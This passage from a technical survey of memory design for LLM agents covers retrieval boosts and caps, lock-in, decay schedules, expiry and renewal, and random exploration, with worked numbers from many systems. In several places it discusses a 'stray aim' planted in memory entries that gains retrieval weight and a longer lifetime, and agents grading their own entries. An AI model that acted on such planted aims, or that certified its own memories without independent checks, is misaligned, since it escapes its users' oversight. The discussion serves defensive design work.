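The guarantee holds only if b covers every term that retrieval raises. If a harness caps the access count but also resets an entry's recency at each retrieval, the reset is a second, uncapped boost. The cap also has to come after any rescaling, because rescaling each term, as *Generative Agents* does, would stretch a capped boost back to 1.

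### From one winner to bounded shares

A cap also changes what happens in the long run. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, study a general version of the retrieval lottery, in which an entry with count n has a chance proportional to some function F(n). One entry eventually wins every draw if and only if the sum

1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + …

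is finite for at least one entry.

If the harness selects by softmax, F(n) is proportional to e^(B(n)/T), where B(n) is the boost and T is the temperature. With a linear boost, the terms 1/F(n) shrink geometrically and their sum is finite, so one entry always takes over, however small the boost per retrieval. With the logarithmic boost in the table, one entry takes over only if T is below 0.05. With a capped boost, the terms stop shrinking once the boost reaches the cap, so the sum is infinite and no entry can take over.

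For example, suppose two entries are equally relevant, T is 0.05, and the harness has retrieved the first entry 50 times and the second never. The second entry's chance of being retrieved next is about 1 in 22,000 with the linear boost, 2% with the logarithmic boost and 27% with the hard cap. Under the cap, it needs about 15 more draws on average to be retrieved five times and reach the full boost. The two boosts are then equal and cancel out, so each entry gets half of the retrievals. More generally, the long-run shares under a cap are the same as relevance alone would produce.

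Strict top-k retrieval has no random draw to bring back a neglected entry, so the size of the cap matters more. In the earlier example of two topics, each entry was 0.20 more relevant to its own half of the requests, and an uncapped boost of 0.05 per retrieval made lock-in certain. A cap below 0.20 rules it out. A cap of 0.25 is slightly too loose to do that, but if ties go to the more relevant entry, it allows lock-in only when the first five requests all favour the same entry, which has a probability of 1 in 16.

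### Logarithms in use

Several published systems use a logarithm, though they often apply it to how fast an entry fades. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory V3.3*, describes a memory for coding agents that gives each entry a strength

S = α · ln(1 + n) + terms for importance, confirmations and emotional salience

with a minimum value and α = 2. The share of an entry that the system "retains" after t hours without access is e^(−t/S). Fifty accesses contribute 7.9 to the strength, compared with 1.4 for a single access.

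In a 30-day simulation with 170 facts, facts accessed daily reached an average strength of 11.28, compared with 1.69 for facts accessed once. The roughly 30 accesses contributed about 6.9 of the 11.28, and importance and confirmations contributed most of the rest. Bhardwaj reports this as a 6.7-fold difference in strength, but the exponential in the retention formula makes the difference in retention much larger. Twelve hours after the last access, retention is 0.345 for the facts accessed daily and below 0.001 for those accessed once, a ratio of more than 400. The system deletes entries when their retention falls to 0.05, so frequent access has a large overall effect despite the logarithm in the strength formula.

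Separately, entries from a completely untrusted source fade three times as fast as those from a fully trusted one. This would help against an aim planted by an outsider but do little against one that a trusted agent wrote itself.

OpenMemory's *Decay Algorithm* page slows an entry's decay with a multiplier of 1 + 0.3 · ln(1 + n), where n is the number of accesses. The multiplier is about 2.2 after 50 accesses and has no upper limit. The page also has a bounded reinforcement rule, which moves an entry's strength 15% of the remaining way to 1 each time. A strength of 0.30 rises to 0.41, then 0.49 and 0.57, but never passes 1.

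Mnemo, a software library for agent memory, caps an entry's total weight rather than the boost from retrieval. It halves the weight for every week since the last access, adds a boost of 0.05 · log₂(1 + n) for n accesses, and caps the sum at 1. After 50 accesses, the boost is 0.28. The boost has no effect just after an access, when the weight is already 1, but it never fades, so an entry with 50 accesses that has gone unused for a year still weighs as much as a never-retrieved one that is 13 days old.

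Mnemo's default settings come from a quick series of tests on a version of LongMemEval. If the tests used a fresh store for each question, as the benchmark normally does, they provide little evidence about how large the boost should be.

### Letting the user decide

*H-MEM* (Sun and Zeng, 2025) boosts a memory when the user reacts well to it, not when it is retrieved. After the model uses a memory in an answer, a language model classifies the user's reply as approval, rebuttal or neither. Approval multiplies the memory's weight by a factor above one, and rebuttal multiplies it by a factor below one. Without feedback, the weight decays.

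This lets the score fall when the memory is wrong, whereas a plain access count can't fall. But the increases compound, and the paper states no upper limit. If each approval raised the weight by 10%, 50 approvals would multiply it by 117. The weight also needs a cap because H-MEM shows it to the model as a confidence level. H-MEM finds memories by similarity, so a high weight makes the model trust a memory more without raising its rank. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* showed that inflated scores can do harm this way even when they don't affect retrieval.

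Users can only object to what they notice. In the research assistant example, a user who likes a well-written outline might approve it without realising that the extra section came from a stray aim. The entry containing that aim would then gain weight.

H-MEM scored higher on average than five other memory methods on LoCoMo with each of the six small models tested. The ablation removed its layered storage and retrieval but not its feedback weights, so it is unclear whether the weights contributed.

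### A multiplier from 0.3 to 1.5

Mem0's *Memory Decay*, a documentation page for a commercial memory service, describes an optional setting that multiplies each memory's relevance score by a factor based on its access history. The factor is 1.5 just after an access, between 0.6 and 1.0 after a few idle days, and never below 0.3. The service records at most the last 20 accesses of each memory. A memory counts as accessed whenever a search returns it, even if the agent doesn't use it. New memories start near 1.5, so they have a boost when competing with older memories that are retrieved often.

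According to the documentation, these bounds let the factor reorder results without dominating relevance. Mem0's launch post adds that strong matches still win when they are old. The bounds are real, but they are wide. A fresh memory X can outrank an idle memory Y whenever

1.5 · r(X) > 0.3 · r(Y)

or, in other words, whenever Y is less than 1.5 / 0.3 = 5 times as relevant. For example, a fresh memory with a relevance of 0.18 ties with an idle one at 0.90, since both end up with a score of 0.27. In the six-entry example, A1 is only 1.4 times as relevant as D, so access history could put the six entries in any order. To stop an entry from displacing one that is more than 10% more relevant, the highest factor could be only 1.1 times the lowest.

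In Mem0's *Agent Memory Staleness*, an engineer tested the setting on eight memories after twelve rounds of warm-up searches to build up access histories. The expected memory came first for three of the four test questions with the setting on, and for two with it off. On the question of what Alice prefers for breakfast, the outdated answer had a slightly higher relevance score than the current one (0.3144 versus 0.3136), but the multiplier put the current answer clearly ahead.

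But the setting failed badly on a question about a penicillin allergy. The allergy record ranked first at 0.3179 with the setting off and dropped out of the top five with it on. An article about the discovery of penicillin, which the warm-up had retrieved repeatedly, ranked first instead at 0.3920. The setting multiplied the scores of the other recently accessed memories by about 1.5, so the article's relevance before the boost was probably about 0.26. With an additive cap of 0.05, the article would have scored about 0.31, and the allergy record would have stayed first. The same cap would have been more than enough to separate the breakfast answers.

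The test shows how strongly the multiplier acts but not how often access history is a good guide, because the warm-up determined which memories had been accessed. The engineer recommends leaving the setting off for facts that stay true until someone revokes them, such as allergies, legal commitments and access needs.

### What should count as a retrieval

A designer also has to decide which retrievals count toward n. One option is to limit how much boost an entry can earn in a given period. If an agent retries a failing task all afternoon and retrieves the same note 50 times, the logarithmic rule adds 0.20. Counting at most one retrieval per day reduces this to 0.03. An entry can still earn a high boost, but only over weeks, so a reviewer has more time to notice it.

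Another option is to count **distinct queries**. If those 50 retrievals came from four different requests, the boost would be 0.05 · ln 5 = 0.08. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* page describes a rule of this kind in an agent's memory system, which decides every night which short-term notes to promote to a permanent file. It combines six signals:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Average relevance when retrieved | 0.30 |
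| Frequency | 0.24 |
| Number of distinct queries | 0.15 |
| Recency | 0.15 |
| Recurrence on several days | 0.10 |
| Density of concepts | 0.06 |

A note must also pass separate minimums for its total score, its number of retrievals and its number of distinct queries, so one question repeated many times can't promote it. OpenClaw removes recalled text from session transcripts before learning from them, so the agent doesn't store a retrieved note again as a new one. It also excludes scheduled jobs and sub-agents, because their repeated searches could inflate the counts.

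Even so, retrieval can raise frequency, distinct queries and recurrence, whose weights total 0.49. A cap calculated from the frequency weight alone would be about half the true figure. Different wordings of one request may also count as distinct queries, unless the system groups them by meaning.

A harness can also boost an entry only when the agent uses it, as MemArchitect does, instead of whenever it appears in the context. This stops entries from gaining a boost just because they fill the last place in every context. The harness needs some evidence of use, and if the agent supplies it, the agent's grading errors affect the boost. An entry containing a stray aim can still earn the boost, too, because an agent that follows the aim has used the entry.

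Finally, the cap can apply to **clusters** of similar entries. Suppose A1, A2, A3 and B have all earned the full boost of 0.05. B then scores 0.81 and A3 0.84, so the stray aim's entries keep all three places. If the three A entries share a single boost of 0.05, each gets about 0.017, so A3 drops to 0.807 and B takes third place. Rewording an idea also earns it no additional boost under a cluster cap, provided that the new wording falls in the same cluster.

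### What a smaller boost costs

A memory's retrieval count can be informative. Mem0 argues that a memory that keeps being selected is one the agent needs in practice. But the count is partly a product of the ranking rule, and some entries are hubs that match almost any query. Which effect is stronger depends on the store.

No study in this literature isolates the cap by running the same agent with a capped boost, an uncapped boost and no boost. The nearest evidence comes from Hu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, who did the opposite of boosting. They lowered the scores of frequently retrieved memories by multiplying relevance by

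1 − λ · n / (n + κ)

The fraction n / (n + κ) rises quickly at first and then levels off below 1. With κ = 3 and λ = 0.5, one retrieval lowers a score by 12.5%, 50 retrievals lower it by 47%, and the reduction never exceeds 50%.

On 1,527 LoCoMo questions with word-matching retrieval, this penalty raised the share of needed passages among the top ten from 51.9% to 53.4%. The improvement disappeared when the researchers reversed the sign, raising the scores of frequently retrieved memories by the same average amount. An access boost would therefore probably not have helped on this test, and a designer would have lost little by removing one.

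Bounding the penalty was important. Hu and colleagues tried 15 combinations of κ and λ, and most of them helped, but recall fell by 20 points with κ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. At those settings, one retrieval removes 60% of a memory's score, and 50 retrievals remove 89%. This result concerns a penalty rather than a boost, but it suggests that a large adjustment based on access counts can do far more harm than a small one does good.

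Whether the penalty helps also depends on how often the needed passage has been retrieved before. The researchers tested this on questions for which the harness had already retrieved at least four of the ten competing memories. If it had never retrieved the needed passage, the penalty raised recall by 5.3 points. If it had retrieved that passage three to nine times, the penalty lowered recall by 2.9 points, because the passage had been retrieved often for being useful. In a separate experiment, the researchers set the retrieval counts by hand. Giving 32 past retrievals to the irrelevant memories in the top ten raised recall by 5.4 points, while giving them to the needed ones lowered it by 29.9. Demoting a useful memory is therefore much worse than failing to demote a useless one, which favors removing a boost before trying a penalty.

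Penalising every retrieved memory was less reliable outside LoCoMo. On a benchmark of workplace group conversations, it lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points in three of five memory systems and raised it by 0.4 to 0.6 points in the other two. Using a trained model to select which memories to penalise raised accuracy in all five. Agents that do repetitive work might benefit more from a boost than these question-answering tests suggest.

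Until someone tests a cap directly, it makes sense to use the boost only to break near-ties. A designer could reword a sample of requests, measure how much each entry's relevance changes, and set b to about that size. Differences smaller than this are mostly noise, so letting access history decide them does little harm. The breakfast answers, which differed by 0.0008, are a clear example.

A cap alone is unlikely to spread retrieval evenly, because most of the concentration Song and Cai measured did not depend on favouring frequently accessed states.

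### Entries that need no boost

The guarantee applies to every entry with a large enough lead in relevance, including an unwanted one. In the six-entry example with a cap of 0.05, only A2 and A3 can overtake A1, so A1 is always among the three entries retrieved. At b = 0, the harness returns A1, A2 and A3, as it did before any boost was added.

The feedback can also continue through relevance. After reading A1, the agent may write its next search in A1's words, which raises the entry's cosine similarity to the query. A rise in relevance from 0.82 to 0.90 would be larger than any boost the cap allows, and it would not depend on A1's access count. Ranking entries against both the user's original request and the agent's search would reduce this effect, but A1 would still come first whenever the user's own words match it best.

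## Decay schedules and what resets them

Decay is supposed to make old entries give way to newer ones, which a cap on the gains from past retrievals does not do. Each entry has a strength that starts at 1 and falls as the entry ages. In many systems, age is measured from the last retrieval, so frequent retrieval can keep a dominant entry from decaying.

### Three decay curves

The most common rule is exponential:

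strength = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the entry's age and h is its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its strength. The same rule often appears in papers as e^(−λt), with λ = ln 2 / h.

ACT-R, a model of human memory that the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed, uses a power law. It gives every past use of a memory its own trace and adds the traces up:

activation = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + …)

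where tⱼ is the time since use j, and d is usually 0.5.

The third rule is the Weibull curve, which *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes as more flexible than an exponential:

strength = e^(−(t/η)^κ)

The scale η sets how long forgetting takes, and the shape κ sets when most of it happens. With κ below 1, an entry loses strength quickly at first and slowly later. At κ = 1, the decay is exponential. With κ above 1, the entry keeps most of its strength for a while and then drops steeply.

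The table compares the curves when each has a strength of 0.5 at 30 days. (The power law here is (1 + t/10)^(−0.5), which keeps a new entry's strength at 1.)

| Age | Exponential | Power law | Weibull, κ = 0.5 | Weibull, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 7 days | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 30 days | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90 days | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
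| 180 days | 0.016 | 0.23 | 0.18 | about 0 |

The choice between exponential and power-law decay matters mainly for old entries. At 180 days, an entry is about 15 times as strong under the power law as under the exponential. Under the power law, age differences also matter less as entries get older. If a harness multiplies relevance by exponential strength, an entry counts half as much as one written 30 days later, however old both are. Under the power law, a 210-day-old entry counts only 7% less than a 180-day-old one, so relevance mostly decides between them.

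ACT-R's sum includes an access boost. After half a year, the summed traces of a memory used every week are about 45 times the single trace of a memory not used since the first day. Doubling the number of uses over the same period adds about ln 2 to the activation, so the rule behaves much like the logarithmic boost described earlier.

### Lowering the rank, archiving and deleting

The mildest way for the harness to handle an entry with low strength is to lower its rank but keep it in the store, where a close enough match can still retrieve it. How close the match must be depends on whether the strength has a floor, such as the 0.3 in Mem0's multiplier.

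A harness can also move weak entries to an archive. Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, describe a system that converts each conversation turn into short facts. Facts whose strength falls below 0.1 move from the working tier to a searchable archive. An early version searched the archive only when the working tier returned nothing convincing. This fallback almost never helped, so the system now searches both tiers for every question. Archived facts can therefore still enter the context, and archiving has little effect on what the agent reads.

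In *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), memories fade through repeated summarising rather than on a timer. The agent, Hippocam, keeps summarising its older history, so experience it doesn't use becomes more and more abstract. Recalling an entry protects it, because whatever the agent recalls goes into the next summary along with its new work. The original messages are kept beneath the summaries, and the agent can work back to them step by step when it needs a detail. Hippocam answered 77.6% of LoCoMo questions correctly, the best result of the seven systems compared, although the test doesn't isolate the effect of fading.

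Of these designs, only deletion reliably saves space, and it can't be undone. If the harness deletes an entry it never retrieved, it can't find out whether the entry was any good. Anand and colleagues had an independent model audit two pruning rules, and it classified 64% of one rule's operations and 84% of the other's as having lost information.

Some systems combine these responses. Bhardwaj's memory system, for example, sorts entries by retention into active (above 0.8), warm, cold (down to 0.2) and archived tiers before deleting them.

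### Where the clock starts

Hu and colleagues distinguish forgetting based on when an entry was created from forgetting based on how often the agent retrieves it. The two are easy to confuse because they can use the same formula and differ only in what t means. The next table applies a 30-day half-life to four entries that are all 180 days old, with the clock starting at creation, at the last retrieval, or at the last time someone confirmed the entry was still right.

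| Entry | From creation | From last retrieval | From last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved every week, never checked | 0.016 | 0.85 or more | 0.016 |
| Last retrieved 90 days ago, never checked | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| Never retrieved, never checked | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Never retrieved, checked 30 days ago | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.50 |

When each retrieval resets the decay clock, the entry retrieved every week never falls below a strength of 0.85, however old it is, while the neglected entry falls to 0.016. If the harness multiplies strength by relevance, the neglected entry must be at least 54 times as relevant to rank higher. This kind of decay therefore spares the dominant entries and removes the neglected ones, which is the opposite of what a store with lock-in needs.

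If two entries start out equal and the harness retrieves only the first each week, the relevance advantage that the second needs to outrank it grows by 17.5% with every further week of neglect. When a later request suits the second entry better, its advantage may be too small. *Generative Agents* limits this disadvantage by adding strength to relevance, though the limit is high.

This design is nonetheless standard, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as the general rule for decay in memory retrieval. It makes sense for a cache of recently used files, where a computer loses little by guessing wrong because it can fetch the other files from disk, but a memory store that deletes weak entries has no backup to recover them from.

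A creation clock adds no feedback. All four entries in the table have the same strength, so relevance determines their ranking. But useful knowledge fades as fast as useless knowledge. The strength of a coding agent's test command would drop to 0.016 after 180 days even if the agent had used it that morning.

When decay is measured from an entry's creation date, an agent can also reset it by rewriting the entry. If it reads a six-month-old note and mentions its content in today's session summary, the summary starts at full strength. Merging entries can have the same effect, as in Anand and colleagues' system, where a merged entry takes the latest date among its sources. To prevent these resets, the harness has to record which entries were in the context when the agent wrote a new one, and give near-copies the original date.

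How quickly entries decay also depends on the unit of time. Edogun and colleagues count conversation turns, so nothing decays while the agent is idle, but a busy afternoon can push an entry below the threshold. If the schedule uses days instead, the agent's notes on a project may expire during a two-month break.

### Retrieval that slows decay

*MemoryBank* popularised the retrieval clock for language models. In 2023, Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, proposed the rule

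R = e^(−t/S)

where R is the share of a memory that remains, t is the time since its last use and S is its strength. S starts at 1. Each time the chatbot recalls the memory, S rises by 1 and t returns to 0. The rule borrows from Hermann Ebbinghaus, the nineteenth-century psychologist who measured how quickly people forget. Zhong and colleagues wanted forgetting to make an AI companion seem more natural, and they called their model exploratory and highly simplified.

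Each recall restarts the decay and permanently slows it by raising S, which has no upper limit. With t in days, a memory that has never been recalled falls to 0.0009 after a week. After ten recalls, S is 11, and a week without another recall leaves the memory at 0.53. After a year of weekly recalls, even a month without one leaves it at 0.57.

The system in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) adopts the rule and deletes memories whose R falls below a threshold. If that threshold were 0.1, a memory would last 2.3 days without any recall and 25 days after ten recalls. The system's tests did not simulate the passage of time, so they provide no evidence about whether this forgetting helps.

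In Edogun and colleagues' system, retrieval slows decay by a constant factor instead of a constant amount. The decay rate per turn is

λ = λ₀ · e^(−0.15k)

where k is the number of retrievals and λ₀ is 0.05 for ordinary facts. A fact that the system never retrieves leaves the working tier after 46 turns. Ten retrievals extend this to 206 turns and twenty to about 925, counted from the last retrieval. Every fact that a search returns gets this benefit, whether or not it contributes to the answer.

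Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, count age from creation, but retrieval still affects decay in several ways. Each entry has an importance score

I = α · relevance to recent context + β · f / (1 + f) + γ · e^(−δ · age)

where f is the access count, with recent accesses weighted more heavily. The importance score then sets the decay rate:

strength = initial strength · e^(−λ · age^b), with λ = 0.1 · e^(−μI)

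An entry moves to the long-term layer when its importance, I, reaches 0.7 and returns to the short-term layer when I drops below 0.3. The decay exponent b is 0.8 in the long-term layer and 1.2 in the short-term layer. At I = 0, the half-life is 11.25 days in the long-term layer and 5.02 days in the short-term layer, and higher importance lengthens both. Retrieval raises f, which raises I, so it slows decay and can move an entry into the long-term layer.

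Each access also restores some strength:

new strength = v + Δ · (1 − v) · e^(−n/N)

Here v is the current strength, Δ is the basic size of the reinforcement, and n is the number of accesses within a recent window. The last factor reduces the reinforcement as n grows. For example, with Δ = 0.5 and N = 5, an access raises a strength of 0.40 to 0.70 if there were no others in the window, but only to 0.44 if there were ten. This works well against a burst of retrievals but does little against regular, spaced ones, because an entry retrieved once a week gets the full reinforcement every time if the window is shorter than a week.

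FadeMem also merges related entries, and the more entries it merges, the more slowly the result decays. Merging four entries divides the decay rate by 1 + ln 4 ≈ 2.4, which roughly triples the half-life in the long-term layer. An agent that keeps restating an idea would therefore make it last longer.

In a 30-day simulation, Wei and colleagues found that important memories decayed three to five times more slowly than the baseline, and that 23% of the low-importance memories moved into the long-term layer because of how they were accessed. FadeMem retained 82.1% of critical facts, such as user preferences, while using 55% of the storage. Mem0 scored 78.4% even though it kept everything, so the measure must reflect more than deletion. On LoCoMo questions that combine several facts, FadeMem scored 29.43 and Mem0 28.37 on F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer.

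The method clearly saves storage, but the source of its accuracy is uncertain because no test removed decay alone. Removing the merging step lowered F1 to 13.63, and removing the two layers lowered it to 19.45.

### Expiry dates and renewal

Enforced decay applies to entries regardless of how often they are retrieved. The simplest form is a fixed expiry date, where the harness removes an entry a set number of days after its creation. This puts a hard limit on how long any entry can dominate, provided that copies inherit the original's expiry date.

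The drawback is that the agent has to relearn everything it still needs. Renewing a memory after a fresh check avoids this. GitHub (2026) announced such a scheme for Copilot, its coding assistant, whose memories expire after 28 days. According to GitHub's documentation, the timer may restart when Copilot validates a memory and uses it. In its article on the design, GitHub (2026) explains that every memory cites the code that supports it. Before relying on a memory about, say, a logging convention, the agent checks it against the current code. GitHub preferred this to a separate clean-up service because facts are hard to find but easy to verify.

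If the code has changed, the check prevents an outdated note from being kept just because it was retrieved often. But the check doesn't help neglected entries, because the agent validates an entry only when it is about to use it. A correct note that no query has matched for 28 days is deleted without being checked. To protect such notes, the harness would have to review entries on a schedule as well as on demand.

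The check also needs an independent source. Code can serve as that source for facts, but the person responsible must confirm an instruction such as "give more room to this topic." If the agent only asks itself whether the entry still seems right, it is again grading itself when it renews the entry.

### What decay costs

Forgetting is useful because it can remove outdated facts. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether memory systems can tell current facts from outdated ones. Answers passed 75.8% of the time when the context contained no outdated facts and 6.0% of the time when it did. Whether decay helps depends on whether it removes the right entries.

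In one of the few direct measurements, Edogun and colleagues found that adding decay strength to the ranking score lowered answer reachability (roughly, how often retrieval brings up what the answer needs) by 5.3 points. They switched the addition off, and strength now only decides which tier holds a fact.

Their main experiment compared the whole system with ordinary retrieval from transcripts. Both systems answered the same 1,985 LoCoMo questions, one right after the other, with the same model writing the answers. The harness opened the memory read-only so that answering a question wouldn't reinforce the facts it retrieved and change the memory for later questions. Because the answers were paired, the researchers could base their significance test on the 512 questions where exactly one system was right.

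| Questions | Memory with decay | Transcript retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard categories | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Adversarial category | 35.9% | 50.4% |
| All five categories | 63.4% | 61.4% |

The memory system used 34% less retrieved text. Its lead was statistically clear on the four standard categories but not on all five. Very little of this can be credited to decay. The largest gain, 25.5 points on questions about time, came from converting phrases such as "two weekends ago" into dates when storing a fact. The losses came mostly from questions whose expected answers repeated the original wording, which the stored facts had dropped.

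*ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) compared decay rules in a simulation of 1,000 facts over 30 days. The area under the retention curve is 1 if the system forgets nothing.

| Rule | Area under the curve | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No decay | 1.000 | 100% |
| FSRS, with scheduled reviews | 0.767 | 84% |
| ZenBrain's combination | 0.499 | 14.8% |
| Ebbinghaus curve alone | 0.396 | 0% |

The ranking shows how much the resets matter, but not which memory is most useful, because a rule that never forgets ranks first by definition. FSRS comes from flashcard programs, which schedule a review when the learner is likely to be forgetting something. A harness could use such a schedule to reach entries that no query has matched, and check them before restoring their strength.

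Bering also measured how decay affects retrieval, using 600 LoCoMo facts and 200 queries over 14 simulated days. Switching decay off changed the precision of the top five results by 0.002. Retrieval without any of ZenBrain's mechanisms did better than ZenBrain did with or without decay.

A longer simulation produced a much larger effect. After 14 days, a simple memory with a decay rate of 0.15 per day had a precision of 0.163, compared with 0.346 for a memory without decay, and by day 30 its precision was zero. The full ZenBrain version had the same basic decay rate and lost nothing in 60 days. However, only the simple memory hid facts whose strength was below 0.1, and at that decay rate even a fact that starts at full strength falls below this threshold after about 15 days. The versions also differed in their initial strengths and in how strength affected the score. The collapse is therefore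 evidence about the threshold more than about the decay curve. If all facts lose strength at the same rate, their order stays the same, but a threshold eventually hides them all.

### Rare facts suffer most

Decay can harm some kinds of questions much more than an average over all questions shows. When Anand and colleagues let an entry's importance fall with age along a Weibull curve, the share of needed passages among the top five fell by only 0.28 points overall, but by 5.92 points on questions that combine several facts. (The paper's main text gives a range of 4.60 to 5.92 points for decay, but its detailed results attribute the smaller losses to two other mechanisms that restrict credit.) Such questions often depend on a remark from many sessions ago that hasn't been needed since, and losing one fact is enough to spoil the answer.

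A short calculation shows why a retrieval clock is especially hard on these entries. Suppose the harness deletes an entry after 28 days without use, and the need for it arises at random, once every m days on average. The chance that the entry is gone before the next need is

e^(−28/m)

This is 2% for an entry needed weekly, 39% for one needed every 30 days, 73% for every 90 days and 93% for once a year. The formula leaves out what happens if the entry is missing. A note on how to restore a database from backup may be needed only once a year, but may then matter more than everything else in the store. The same is often true of warnings and corrections.

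Longer lifetimes for everything would keep these notes, but would also keep last month's flight times. Many designers therefore give different kinds of entry different lifetimes. Mullick and Tüzün sort facts about a user into eleven categories and count age from creation:

| Kind of fact | Half-life |
|---|---|
| Identity, relationships | 19 days |
| Intellectual interests | 14 days |
| Health, projects | 12 days |
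| Hobbies | 8 days |
| Preferences and habits | 6 days |
| Finances, obligations | 5 days |
| Logistics, such as a flight tomorrow | 4 days |

Facts that fit no category have a half-life of 10 days. For obligations and logistics, the system also uses the date of the event. The memory of a deadline gets stronger as the deadline approaches and expires once it has passed, which isn't possible when decay depends only on elapsed time.

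Mullick and Tüzün argue that no single weight for decay relative to similarity suits every fact. They formed 1,566 pairs, each with one fact that the system should keep and one that it should suppress. In 99.8% of the pairs, no weight worked for both facts. The exact half-lives mattered much less. In ten of the eleven categories, making decay four times faster or slower barely changed which facts the system retrieved.

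The gain was mainly fewer invented answers. When the researchers replaced the categories with generic rules, the share of correct answers didn't change significantly, but the share of invented ones rose from 12.0% to 24.2%. The categories also guide search and the replacement of old facts, so decay alone doesn't explain the difference. *Caching for the Future* (2026), which bases its design on how scrub jays hide food, found a similar pattern. Removing decay by type changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, but the system's generalisation score fell from +10.8 to +1.9.

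Even a well-chosen lifetime is a crude way to handle a fact that has been replaced by a newer one. Mullick and Tüzün prove that a score based only on similarity and age can't always tell a replaced fact from a valid one, because two histories can give identical values but need different rankings. Their system therefore records which attribute each fact describes. When a user moves from Istanbul to London, the new address replaces the old one at once, but "thinking about moving to London" doesn't change the address.

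### Entries in the wrong category

Once lifetimes differ, the label on an entry determines how long it survives. After 30 days, a fact labelled as identity still has a strength of 0.33, compared with 0.006 for one labelled as logistics. A flight time mislabelled as identity would then count about 60 times as much as it should. The difference is greater in Edogun and colleagues' system, where short-lived facts leave the working tier after about three turns, while "core anchors", such as statements about who the user is, never decay.

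Language models usually assign these labels, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. When three judges classified facts for Mullick and Tüzün, their agreement was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An early version of the system put about 38% of all facts under identity, the category with the slowest decay, and the researchers had to split that category into identity, hobbies and preferences.

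The system now lets a fact belong partly to several categories and uses the weighted average of their half-lives, so a fact that is half logistics and half identity gets a half-life of 11.5 days instead of 4. This makes errors less severe but doesn't remove them.

An entry's wording alone can change its label. "Give the topic its own section in this outline" looks like a detail of one project, but "this team cares deeply about the topic" looks like a fact about the users' identity. If the agent summarises the first as the second, the entry gets a longer lifetime even though nobody has confirmed it. A harness can guard against this by starting every entry the agent writes in a short-lived category and asking a person before making one permanent.

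## Random retrieval and exploration bonuses

Diverse selection, caps and decay all reorder entries using information the harness already has about them. They may happen to bring a useful entry that was ranked too low into the context, but only exploration deliberately retrieves low-ranked entries to test them.

### Why low scores go uncorrected

Failures can lower a score that is too high, as they did in the Memory Worth simulations, but an entry whose score is too low stays out of the context, so no result ever contradicts the score.

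Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *UPLIFTMEM*, put numbers on this. Their system, UpliftMem, predicts how much better an agent will do a task with a given set of entries than with no memory at all. During training, it builds the set one entry at a time, choosing each addition by softmax, with temperature τ, over the gains (the predicted improvement from adding each entry). Each step has a deficit, which is the best gain available minus the gain of the entry chosen. The paper's Proposition 1 limits the chance p that the system ever assembles a particular set:

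p ≤ e^(−d₁/τ) + e^(−d₂/τ) + …

There is one term for each order in which the system could add the entries, and d is the total deficit along that order. The limit therefore shrinks exponentially as the predicted gains fall further below the best ones.

Suppose one note names a backup server and another gives the command for restoring from it. Neither is useful without the other, and the system predicts that retrieving just one would lower the result by 0.5. With τ = 0.1, the chance of retrieving the pair is at most 2 · e^(−5), or 1.3%, even if the system correctly predicts that the two together would help. The system would need an average of at least 74 attempts at the task to try the pair once. After 50 attempts, there is at least a 51% chance that it has never tried the pair.

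A further result shows what the missing trials cost. Imagine two worlds that differ only in that a set of entries helps the agent in one and harms it in the other. Until the harness retrieves that set, its records look the same in both worlds. After n tasks, any method of judging the set from those records must therefore get it wrong in at least one of the worlds with a probability of at least

½ · (1 − p)ⁿ

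With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 18%. Under strict top-k retrieval, an entry that never ranks in the top k has p = 0, so the figure stays at 50%, no better than chance, however long the agent runs. The proof assumes that results for other entries are no evidence about this one. Results for similar entries usually do give some indication, but only a trial of the entry itself can confirm it.

### One random place per query

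The simplest remedy is to retrieve all but one entry by score and draw the last at random. The idea comes from web search. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) raised the concern that ranking pages by popularity shut out good new ones. Their scheme puts pages chosen for promotion in a randomly ordered list and ranks the others by popularity. The top few pages in the popularity ranking keep their positions. Each position below them goes to the next page from the random list with probability r, and otherwise to the next most popular page.

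Pandey and colleagues tried a simple form of promotion on a website of jokes and quotations, with 962 volunteers over 45 days. One group saw a list ranked by popularity, and the other saw new pages inserted just below position 20. The share of votes calling an item funny was about 60% higher in the second group. The new pages always went to the same position, so this result supports promoting untested items, but not randomness itself. The researchers added randomness because users might learn to skip a fixed position.

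If the harness fills one place per query at random from a store of 1,000 entries, it draws each entry about once per 1,000 queries on average. The draws are uneven, so it misses about 37% of the entries in the first 1,000 queries and needs about 7,500 queries on average to draw every entry at least once. At 20 queries a day, 7,500 queries take about a year. Shuffling the store and working through it in order would cover every entry in 1,000 queries.

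Even then, a single trial proves little. The task might have succeeded or failed for other reasons, and a note about travel bookings can't be tested on a database error. Drawing the random entry from the 50 most relevant to the query makes a useful trial more likely, but it excludes any entry that never ranks that high. Pandey and colleagues also considered promoting only pages that no monitored user had visited. If 100 of the 1,000 entries have never been retrieved, a similar rule would at first try each one about once per 100 queries.

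If the harness in the six-entry example keeps the two highest-scoring entries and draws the third at random from the other four, the context always contains A1 and A2, and it includes a useful note 75% of the time.

### Sampling by score

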